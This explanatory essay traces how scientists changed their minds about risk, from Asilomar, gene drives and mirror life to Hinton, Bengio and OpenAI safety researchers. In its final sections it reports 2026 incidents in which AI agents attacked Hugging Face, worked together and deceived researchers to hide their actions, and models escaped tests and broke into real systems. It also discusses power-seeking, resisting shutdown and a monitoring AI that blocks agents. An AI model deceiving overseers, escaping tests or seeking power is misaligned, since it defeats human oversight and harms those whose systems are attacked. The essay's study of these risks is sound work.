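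Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH tested the worst case by putting the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus that infects mice at very low doses, into weakened K-12 bacteria. Mice that swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid and injected it by itself, mice did become infected. The DNA could therefore still cause infection, but the bacteria had failed to deliver it. But some constructs with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end could infect mice by injection, though much less efficiently than the virus itself. The papers appeared in 1979, soon after NIH had first relaxed its rules, so they supported a change already under way.

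Supporters of the research also pointed out that by early 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and had seen no harm. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if one study in every thousand caused a disaster, the chance of getting through 250 studies without one would be about 78%.

chance of no disaster = 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A clean safety record was nearly as likely if the danger was rare as if there was none, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of a rare danger. The work on K-12 and polyoma was more informative because it tested whether the feared route of infection worked.

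### James Watson changes sides

James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick and then directed Cold Spring Harbor, signed the 1974 letter. At Asilomar he called for ending the pause without the restrictions one of the panels had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. He voted against the final statement, and by 1977 he was describing the affair as "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters.

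Watson had taken laboratory hazards seriously before. At the 1973 meeting, when a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if cancer could be controlled, Watson objected that the victims might have nothing to do with the research. He had also hoped that the 1974 pause would be short, which was partly why he suggested that the letter announce a meeting. At Asilomar he complained that nobody could measure the risks, and he saw that as a reason not to write rules. Berg agreed about the uncertainty but thought it called for precautions. Szilard and Fermi had disagreed in a similar way about what caution required.

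Self-interest is another possible explanation, though Watson had the same interest when he signed the letter. His laboratory studied tumour viruses, the work that the rules held back longest, and in an interview with Web of Stories he was still complaining that it had to wait until 1979. After signing, he had learned how long a pause could last and how much regulation might follow it, and he probably changed his mind about policy more than about the risk.

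Watson turned out to be right that the danger was small, but this does not show that he had good grounds for saying so in 1975. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore the fact that none of the feared hazards appeared later.

Berg's change of mind is better documented. In February 1978 he wrote *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation* as a follow-up to the 1974 letter. It said that four years of research had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the risks, and that the earlier fears now looked exaggerated. It also opposed new laws. Senator Edward Kennedy had proposed a national commission to license laboratories, and Berg had spent much of the previous two years fighting such plans.

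Private letters show that Berg closely tied the timing of his statement to these bills. In September 1977 Berg (1977) told Daniel Nathans, another signer of the 1974 letter, that if the bills died "our public statement would be unnecessary". Nathans (1978) approved the final draft, thought it timely, and enclosed a summary of a new bill. The bills lost support, and Berg never published the letter. Its writers had a motive to play down the danger, but the evidence on K-12 had come from other people and had convinced specialists with less at stake. The evidence explains why Berg changed his mind, and the threat of legislation explains why he wanted to say so publicly.

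NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern.

### Kevin Esvelt and gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than half. Modern gene drives use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. If an animal inherits one copy of the drive, the drive cuts the matching place on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring can then inherit the drive, so it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. A drive that disrupts a fertility gene could in principle wipe out a population.

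Esvelt and his colleagues at Harvard described CRISPR gene drives in 2014 and included conservation among the possible uses. The idea appealed to people trying to save native wildlife from invasive pests, especially in New Zealand, which in 2016 announced a plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. But in 2017 Esvelt and the New Zealand geneticist Neil Gemmell wrote in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, "We now believe that inclusion was a mistake". Esvelt told the New York Times, "I feel like I’ve blown it" (Zimmer 2017).

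Zimmer attributes Esvelt's regret to a mathematical model, later published in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018). Some researchers had thought that drives would die out in the wild because cells sometimes repair the drive's cut in a way that changes the target sequence. The drive can then no longer cut that sequence, and the animal's descendants inherit this resistance. Noble and colleagues modeled how far a drive would spread before resistance stopped it.

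Let *P* be the chance that a cut ends with the cell copying the drive, and *f* the reproductive success of carriers compared with normal animals. A carrier with one copy passes the drive to a fraction (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring, where an ordinary gene would reach 1/2. A rare drive therefore tends to spread if

*f* × (1 + *P*) > 1

A gene that reduces its carriers' offspring by 10% has an *f* of 0.9. Without copying, *P* is zero, so *f* × (1 + *P*) is 0.9 and the gene becomes rarer. If half of the cuts lead to copying, the product is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and the drive spreads. Experimenters had measured values of *P* from 0.37 to 0.99.

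The formula assumes an infinite population. In reality, a few released animals may all die without breeding, so the researchers also simulated a population of 500, one birth and one death at a time. They found that releasing ten animals "nearly guarantees invasion". With *P* at 0.5, the drive reached about 35% of the gene pool on average before resistance overtook it. They then simulated five populations of 100 animals each. An average of one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive virtually certain to escape from the first population.

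The number ten does not apply to every species. In species with many surviving young, a few lucky parents can account for most of the next generation, so a small release is more likely to die out. By the paper's calculations, a species with 100 surviving offspring per mating would need a release of about 258 to match a release of ten in the basic model. The main African malaria mosquito, which has roughly ten surviving offspring per mating, would need about 33.

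A more serious limitation of Esvelt's argument is that the model covers drives that alter a population, whereas conservationists wanted drives that suppress one. A suppression drive might wipe out the local rats, and itself with them, before it could spread elsewhere. Esvelt and Gemmell argued that it could still spread because the rats would remain on the island for several years and could stow away on ships. They also thought people would move the rats deliberately, since rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year and someone had already smuggled a rabbit-killing virus into New Zealand. The case against using drives on rats therefore depends on a prediction about human behaviour as well as on the model.

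The same finding made Esvelt more cautious about using drives on rats, but he still supported using them against malaria. A drive that spreads across borders is dangerous if only one country wants it, but could be useful if every affected country wants to be rid of the disease. "I have two kids", he told Zimmer. "If they lived in Africa, I would say do it." He also feared that an unauthorised release would cause a public backlash and delay malaria drives by a decade or more, so restraint in conservation helped to protect malaria drives, the use he cared about most.

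Esvelt's laboratory was also developing a substitute, the "daisy drive", a chain of genetic parts in which each part drives the next. Nothing drives the first part, so it disappears over the generations. The second then begins to disappear, and eventually the drive stops spreading. He and Gemmell conceded that they could be wrong about the old design, since an escape might never happen and Eurasia might do well without its rats, but they thought it unwise to rely on luck.

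### Kate Adamala and mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA. They did so partly because the body breaks these molecules down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs.

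Researchers at first thought mirror organisms would be safe because ordinary life could not infect them, and now think them dangerous for the same reason. *Regenesis*, a 2012 book by the Harvard geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, was enthusiastic about them. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the two expected that mirror life would not interact with ordinary life or catch its infections. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that an organism nothing could infect, eat or recognise might spread without limit, and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. The signers included Church, Esvelt and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal, but continued to build synthetic cells with ordinary molecules.

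*Microbial Primer: Mirror bacteria* sets out the immunological argument. The body first detects bacteria with receptors that fit particular bacterial molecules, much as a glove fits one hand. Mirror versions of those molecules would probably not fit, so the body might never detect the bacteria. White blood cells would also struggle to find, swallow and digest them, since each step depends on molecules fitting together. Some chemical defences do not depend on handedness, but the body might not activate them without first detecting the bacteria.

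Antibodies are more adaptable. According to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, animals can make them against the coat of the anthrax bacterium, which contains mirror-form amino acids, so the immune system is "not completely defenseless". However, the strongest antibody responses need help from T cells, which recognise proteins only after other cells have cut them into short pieces, and the body's enzymes probably could not cut mirror proteins. Antibiotics might also be less effective against mirror bacteria. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports this with computer models, though not with live bacteria.

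The argument has gaps. A mirror bacterium might starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The warning's signatories reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could design a strain to live on them. Experts also disagree about how soon anyone could build a mirror cell, which first requires building a living cell of any kind from scratch, something no one has yet done. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has focused on the dangers at the expense of the opportunities.

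By 2026 the argument was mainly about where to stop. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees on not creating mirror life, but adds that preventing it is proving difficult. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research. Others are preparing in case prevention fails. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes detecting mirror organisms by the direction in which the light they emit twists.

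### Why these biologists could stop

In all three cases someone could describe a specific way the harm might happen, so colleagues could check the claim and work out which experiments to leave out. Berg could drop a single step of his project because Pollack had objected to that step. Some critics of recombinant DNA also had a vaguer worry about tampering with life, but biologists could not have used it to decide which experiments to stop.

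They also stopped early, when they had less to lose. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value when they went on sale in October 1980. A pause at that point would have threatened investors as well as experiments. The scientists also had other work to do. Esvelt had the daisy drive and Adamala had ordinary synthetic cells, whereas a physicist at Los Alamos who objected to the bomb could do little except leave.

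Acting together mattered because a researcher who stops alone may hand the discovery to a rival. In 1971 Lewis was reluctant to share his hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to precautions. Watson wanted samples and listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over, and Lewis sent them the next month. NIH later made recipients sign an agreement, but several failed to honour it. The 1974 letter had much more effect because it came from leaders of the field and asked everyone to stop at the same time.

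These conditions made restraint easier, but they cannot explain who favoured it, since Watson and Berg worked under similar conditions and disagreed. The conditions may also seem more important than they were, because biologists who had similar worries but continued their experiments are harder to find in the record.

Resuming the experiments depended on whether anyone could test the danger safely. Martin and Rowe could test the danger of recombinant DNA with a mouse virus in a sealed laboratory. A field trial of a self-spreading gene drive might itself be the release that people fear, and a full test of mirror bacteria would require someone to make them. If the fears about mirror life are exaggerated, that will be much harder to show than it was for recombinant DNA.

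## What changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and earlier AI researchers?

The AI researchers who changed their minds had less definite worries than the biologists, who could name the organism or the step in an experiment that worried them. Some feared what people would hand over to computers, and others feared what would happen once computers became more intelligent than people.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA in a 1966 paper. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked keywords out of what a person typed and used them to form a reply, for example by turning a remark about being unhappy into a question about being unhappy. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few lines to it and then asked him to leave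 the room. Some psychiatrists were already proposing to treat patients with such programs. He argued that people should never give computers certain tasks, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers became able to do them.

The danger was not entirely new to him, although the book reads like the story of a shock. In his 1966 paper, he had already noted how easily ELIZA created an illusion of understanding, and added that "a certain danger lurks there". People's reactions seem to have convinced him that the danger was larger than he had thought, though he never came to believe that the program was intelligent.

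I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, expected intelligent machines. In a 1965 paper he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

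Writers often report that Good later replaced "survival" with "extinction". The source is an autobiographical statement that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, and that James Barrat quoted in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, four years after Good's death. Good wrote that he "now suspects" the word should be "extinction", which is a little weaker than the usual version, because he thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. He had lost confidence in the governments that would build the machines, but had not changed his theory of what the machines could do.

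### Geoffrey Hinton compares brains with computers

Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when few people thought they had a future. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength, or *weight*, of each connection. The idea came from the brain, and Hinton assumed that making computers more like brains would make them work better. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he says that for "49 of the 50 years" he worked on the subject, he believed brains were better.

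Hinton had long disliked some uses of AI. He loathed autonomous weapons and had left a job in the United States because of government funding of AI research. But he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

A 2015 article in *The New Yorker* gives a better idea of what Hinton meant by ignoring it. The article described a meeting in London at which he predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people. He said he did the research anyway because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", which is close to Oppenheimer's phrase about the hydrogen bomb. He also remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he did not expect machines more intelligent than people before 2070. He therefore accepted a large part of the argument about loss of control eight years before he became famous for warning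 about it, but thought the danger was at least half a century away.

PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022, helped weaken this view because it could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me", Hinton told Lazarus. Google had tried it on new jokes that were not on the web, so PaLM could not simply have copied the explanations. To explain a joke, a system has to work out what the listener expected and how the punchline upset that expectation, and many people had thought a program that predicts the next word could not do this.

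The other part of his change of mind came from research on saving energy. At an October 2023 panel recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre that studies intelligence, Hinton said he had "an epiphany" that spring while thinking about analogue computation.

A digital computer forces each component to be clearly on or off. This uses a lot of power, but it makes every machine behave identically, so the same program can run on any of them. An analogue computer lets currents vary continuously and can do the same arithmetic with far less energy. But no two analogue chips are quite alike, so a network that learns on one chip comes to rely on that chip's quirks, and its weights will not work on another. Hinton calls this *mortal* computation, because what the network has learned dies with the hardware. The brain also computes this way, and runs on about 30 watts.

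Hinton had been trying to make mortal computers practical. In December 2022 he published a paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm, and suggested in it that mortal computation might be the only way to run a very large network on a few watts. The paper supports his later account, since it shows he was still trying to make computers more like brains a few months before he announced that computers might be better.

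### Why identical copies learn faster

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind when he worked out what is lost by using analogue hardware instead of digital. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he explains that thousands of identical digital models can each study a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.

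Suppose two copies of a model have the same weight set at 0.50. One copy is trained on medical papers, and correcting its mistakes would mean raising the weight by 0.04. The other is trained on court judgments, and correcting its mistakes would mean lowering the weight by 0.02. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in both copies.

new weight = old weight + average of the proposed changes = 0.50 + (0.04 − 0.02)/2 = 0.51

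The copies do the same for every other weight. They remain identical, but each now contains something learned from documents that only the other was trained on.

The method works because each weight does the same job in every copy. Two people cannot average their brains, because the connections in one do not correspond to those in the other. The same is true of two analogue chips. One person has to teach another by talking or demonstrating, and the learner has to adjust their brain until the results match. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

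In a remark reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. Bengio puts spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that speed, a person would need to talk without stopping for about 800 years to pass on a trillion bits.

1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 26 billion seconds ≈ 800 years

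This comparison exaggerates the gap. Much of the trillion bits is repetition, and a short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject. Copies trained on similar material produce similar changes, so doubling the number of copies less than doubles what they learn. Hinton was describing training when he told Lazarus that if one agent learns something "all the others know it instantly". The chatbots of 2023 did not change their weights while they talked to users, so nothing one copy picked up in a conversation reached the others.

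Another advantage of digital computers is that they can use *backpropagation*, the learning method Hinton helped make famous. It starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an exact description of the calculation that produced the output, which an analogue chip with unknown quirks can't provide. Hinton notes in his abstract that backpropagation works much better in large networks than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

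He also thought the results showed that digital learning was better than the brain's. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to one trillion he attributed to the technology behind ChatGPT, and said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The "hundreds of times" figure was an impression rather than a measurement. It is a thousand times in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) and thousands of times in Hinton's own abstract.

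Critics had long replied that people need far fewer examples than machines to learn something new. Hinton told the MIT panel that this was unfair because it compared a student with years of education to a network that started with nothing. A trained large language model can also learn a new task from a few examples.

Hinton already knew about the technique, because engineers had been averaging weight changes across many machines for about a decade. He drew a new conclusion from it after PaLM and GPT-4 had made that conclusion easier to believe. He told the panel that digital intelligence was "probably just a better form of intelligence", but that it used too much energy to have evolved without people to build it.

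Some colleagues accepted the same facts without the same shock. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the panel that he had realised four or five years earlier that the best AI systems were moving away from how the brain works. He wanted about a hundred times more research into how they worked. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher, listed sending learned parameters to another machine among several "unfair advantages" of computers, and concluded that machines would do better than people in at least some domains. The technical point is not controversial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a more recent discussion of very capable AI, lists perfect copying among the advantages of digital intelligence, though it notes that analogue computers could in principle use less energy.

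### From better learning to loss of control

Hinton gave two reasons why AI systems that learn faster than people might be dangerous. He told Lazarus that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals, or intermediate steps towards a goal, because this makes the systems more efficient. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that chooses its own subgoals is likely to seek it. He compared this to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon to make his mother pick it up. Hinton also worried about natural selection among AI systems. If several competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being kind to people might not help it do that.

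Hinton had less evidence for this part of the argument. PaLM's jokes and the arithmetic of weight sharing help show how intelligent machines might become, but say little about what those machines would want. He seems to have recognised this. In his abstract, he suggests that machines which did not evolve might be less prone to religion and war than people are. But he adds that probably nobody could stop a superintelligence (an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) that wanted to take control, and concludes that the most urgent question is how to make sure it never wants to.

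### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton told Lazarus that his reasons for resigning were "complicated" and gave three, whereas Hamilton wrote in the same week that he resigned "specifically to share his concerns". Hinton was 75 and finding technical work harder because he kept forgetting details. He wanted to praise Google's safety record, and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to escape the self-censorship he thought inevitable in any organisation, even one that never told its staff what to say.

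Hinton's wish to praise Google is the least expected of these reasons, but he acted on it. He told Lazarus that Google had behaved responsibly by keeping its chatbots private for years, and he blamed Microsoft's deal with OpenAI for forcing it to release them. He later used the same freedom to criticize the company. RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025) reports that when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, he said this showed that its principles "were up for sale".

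### Yoshua Bengio and the argument he had already accepted

Bengio's account is more useful than Hinton's in one respect, because he describes hearing the argument that AI is dangerous, agreeing with it, and carrying on as before.

Bengio had already been concerned about the social effects of AI. He helped to write the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018, and he wanted governments to prohibit discrimination by AI and to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that people cannot specify everything they care about, and that a capable machine may do great harm in pursuing an incomplete goal. The machine would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

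Bengio writes that he understood this "intellectually" but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was good for the world and continued his own.

He lists the arguments that had reassured him: human-level AI was decades to centuries away; the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening; society would enjoy great benefits long before any danger arose; and human-level AI would probably work differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. All of these arguments depend on human-level AI being far off. If it was near, they gave him little reason to carry on, which may be why his views on several questions changed within a few months.

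When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. The ones he found seemed to confirm that neural networks were still poor at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" thinking. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the program had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at this.

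GPT-4's success counted against several papers in which Bengio had argued that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably built GPT-4 without any new principle, using only more computing power and more or better training. He had also spent over two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap. If existing methods had come so far without the missing ingredient, and he might be about to supply it, human-level AI could not be very far away.

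He therefore replaced his estimate of decades to centuries with 5 to 20 years, "with 90% confidence". Counting from 2023, that is 2028 to 2043, with a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives earlier, later or never. He was estimating when AI will match people, not whether that would be catastrophic.

Bengio took part of the next step in his reasoning from a lecture that Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises the lecture, in which Hinton made the same argument about identical copies as in the MIT abstract. Bengio concluded that once a computer had the principles of human intelligence, it would automatically become superhuman, because it could calculate exactly and share what it learned quickly.

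Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The dates fit this account, since Bengio spoke out in March, before Hinton left Google and before the Cambridge lecture. But they were reacting to the same few language models, and by the summer Bengio was also using Hinton's argument. So their agreement is weaker evidence than two opinions based on separate evidence would be, though it still counts for more than one man's opinion.

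In the spring of 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some of his reasons applied even without superintelligence. He had realised that a malicious user could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one at almost no cost, by giving it different instructions or training it on a small amount of extra data. People had also built AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing goals on the internet.

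By his account, the progress of language models first persuaded him that the problem was urgent. He then read more about AI safety, looked closely at whether anyone had solved the problem, and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

### Self-image and a grandchild

Bengio suggests that more than the evidence shaped his views on the dangers of AI. He writes that he had been "looking the other way". Most researchers want to believe that they are good people doing useful work, and they find it painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive. He thinks human nature leads people to push the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Speaking to TIME, he compared the feeling to being told, after a lifetime of trying to do good, "you've actually been building a bomb".

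Bengio also had a grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay and "very present" in his thoughts. Some days he wished he could brush the fears away and be as he was before 2023. Having a grandchild could explain why he stopped avoiding the question of how likely a catastrophe is, but it isn't evidence that one is more likely. It probably did not set off the change, since the child was born about a year before ChatGPT appeared and Bengio dates his growing concern to the months after its release.

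He warns that his thinking is probably still biased, and that the bias could now be in the opposite direction. A researcher who has publicly changed his mind has a new reputation to protect, and may find good news about AI as hard to accept as he once found bad news.

### Hinton's estimates since 2023

Hinton has given many estimates of the danger, but they are hard to compare because they cover different harms and periods. The table draws on Lazarus's interview and four later reports. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) summarises a public conversation. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (字母榜, 2026), both from Chinese outlets, report on interviews he gave to the BBC and The Guardian. Kennedy interviewed him for Channel 4 News in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

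| Date | Hinton's estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A "significant chance" that AI wipes out humanity | Lazarus |
| 2023 | About a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences | 字母榜 |
| July 2025 | A 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | 10% for human extinction is not unreasonable, but nobody knows how to estimate it | 凤凰网科技 |
| October 2026 | A 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within the next few decades | 字母榜 |
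| November 2026 | A "significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity | Kennedy |

These figures show no clear trend. His estimate of how soon a catastrophe might come has changed much more. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he once thought it might come in 30 to 50 years, later thought 10 to 20, and now thinks perhaps 10 or less.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked these predictions that month. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that he called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". According to 字母榜, he also complained that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that the risk was serious. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

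Huang is right that the number isn't based on a calculation, as Hinton had admitted to the BBC two weeks earlier. Hinton had also told the BBC it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how to estimate it. His forecasting record is also mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. However, the lack of a calculation is equally a problem for people who are sure the risk is negligible.

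The evidence Hinton cites has also changed since 2023, when he talked mainly about what AI systems could do. By 2026 he was also citing things they had done. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his remarks on an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw. They worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. Hinton told The Guardian that people had regarded such things as pure fantasy a few years earlier.

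This evidence fills part of the gap in his 2023 argument because it concerns how AI systems behave, not just how well they learn. It shows that agents can pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend and hide that they are doing so. It is weaker evidence that they would try to take control from people altogether.

### What Hinton regrets

In May 2023, the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) said that Hinton regretted his life's work. When Lazarus asked him about it the same week, Hinton answered, "I don't really have regrets." He explained that the benefits had looked large and certain and the risks distant, so working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time", even if the results proved unfortunate.

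The two reports can be reconciled, because a person can regret how something turned out without thinking that he or she chose badly. Hinton has since become gloomier about the outcome. He told the BBC in January 2026 that he was "very sad" about what AI had become (Stellar Moments, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). In November he told The Guardian that people might have been better off never developing AI, and he warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary failure of financial or power systems (Booth, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (TechRadar, 2026) adds that he thinks there is still time to avoid the worst. In these remarks he does not withdraw his claim that the decision was reasonable when he made it.

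Hinton still expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine. When Hassabis predicted that AI could help cure all diseases within ten years, Hinton told RNZ that this was "a bit optimistic", but that he would have believed 25 years.

### Grounds for hope

Hinton has changed his mind more clearly about what to do than about how likely disaster is. In 2023 he told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause, because China would not stop if the West did. By October 2026 he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He also wants independent evaluators to test models for the government, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Since 2023 he has thought that governments might cooperate because no country wants AI to replace people, but he now doubts that they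 will act in time.

Hinton's main technical hope comes from an example he has used for years. In 2023 he told Lazarus that he knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. He said the baby has this control because its mother cannot bear to hear it cry and cares about its welfare. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers try to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct towards people.

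The proposal gives researchers a goal, but Hinton has not explained how to achieve it. In 2023 he told the University of Toronto that people might be able to keep more intelligent machines benevolent, and added, "But maybe not", as quoted in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*. Three years later, in the interview that Ma reports, he said that a more intelligent AI might make people safer if its main concern were their well-being, but "at present, their main concern is not our well-being".

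Bengio has become more hopeful than Hinton, and for a more specific reason. In 2023 he told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity" and that he meant to move into safety research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI. Bengio wants to train it only to explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas most developers train AI systems to imitate people or achieve goals. It would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

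Such a system could also supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was above a set limit. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that this research had made him much more optimistic that a technical solution was possible.

Bengio warned in a 2023 essay that researchers find comfort in reassuring arguments, especially when their self-worth is at stake. That warning may apply to his own optimism about Scientist AI, since he now leads the organisation whose success would justify it. He had also pointed out that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by attaching it to a program that acts on its answers. The design might therefore remove the danger of a machine with hidden goals without preventing people from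 misusing it.

Although Bengio is optimistic about what researchers could build, he remains alarmed about what companies are building. He told The Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, so his case for caution, like Hinton's comparison with the car, does not depend on an exact figure. He was still warning of the dangers in November 2026, in the CBS News interview *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

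## What has changed minds inside AI companies?

Hinton and Bengio put the argument about loss of control aside for much of their careers. Many of the people who have since raised the alarm from inside the companies took it seriously from the start. They joined a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) because they thought AI might be extremely dangerous and wanted to make it safer. When one of them resigns or speaks out, they have often changed their mind about something other than whether AI could be catastrophic.

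### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic, a rival developer, to do the same kind of research.

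Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier. He said he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and discussed it and his departure on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

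Leike and Kokotajlo both thought superhuman AI was dangerous before they joined OpenAI. Leike already researched alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Kokotajlo had published forecasts of very fast progress. They later lost trust in OpenAI. This can still count as a change in risk belief, because the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how careful the builder is. Someone who stops trusting the builder should raise their estimate of the risk, even if they have learned nothing new about the technology. Szilard had changed his mind in much the same way after hearing Byrnes's plans for managing Russia.

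### Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton

In the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems. The OpenAI case was the attack on Hugging Face that Hinton later cited. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies paused some of their tests while adding monitoring.

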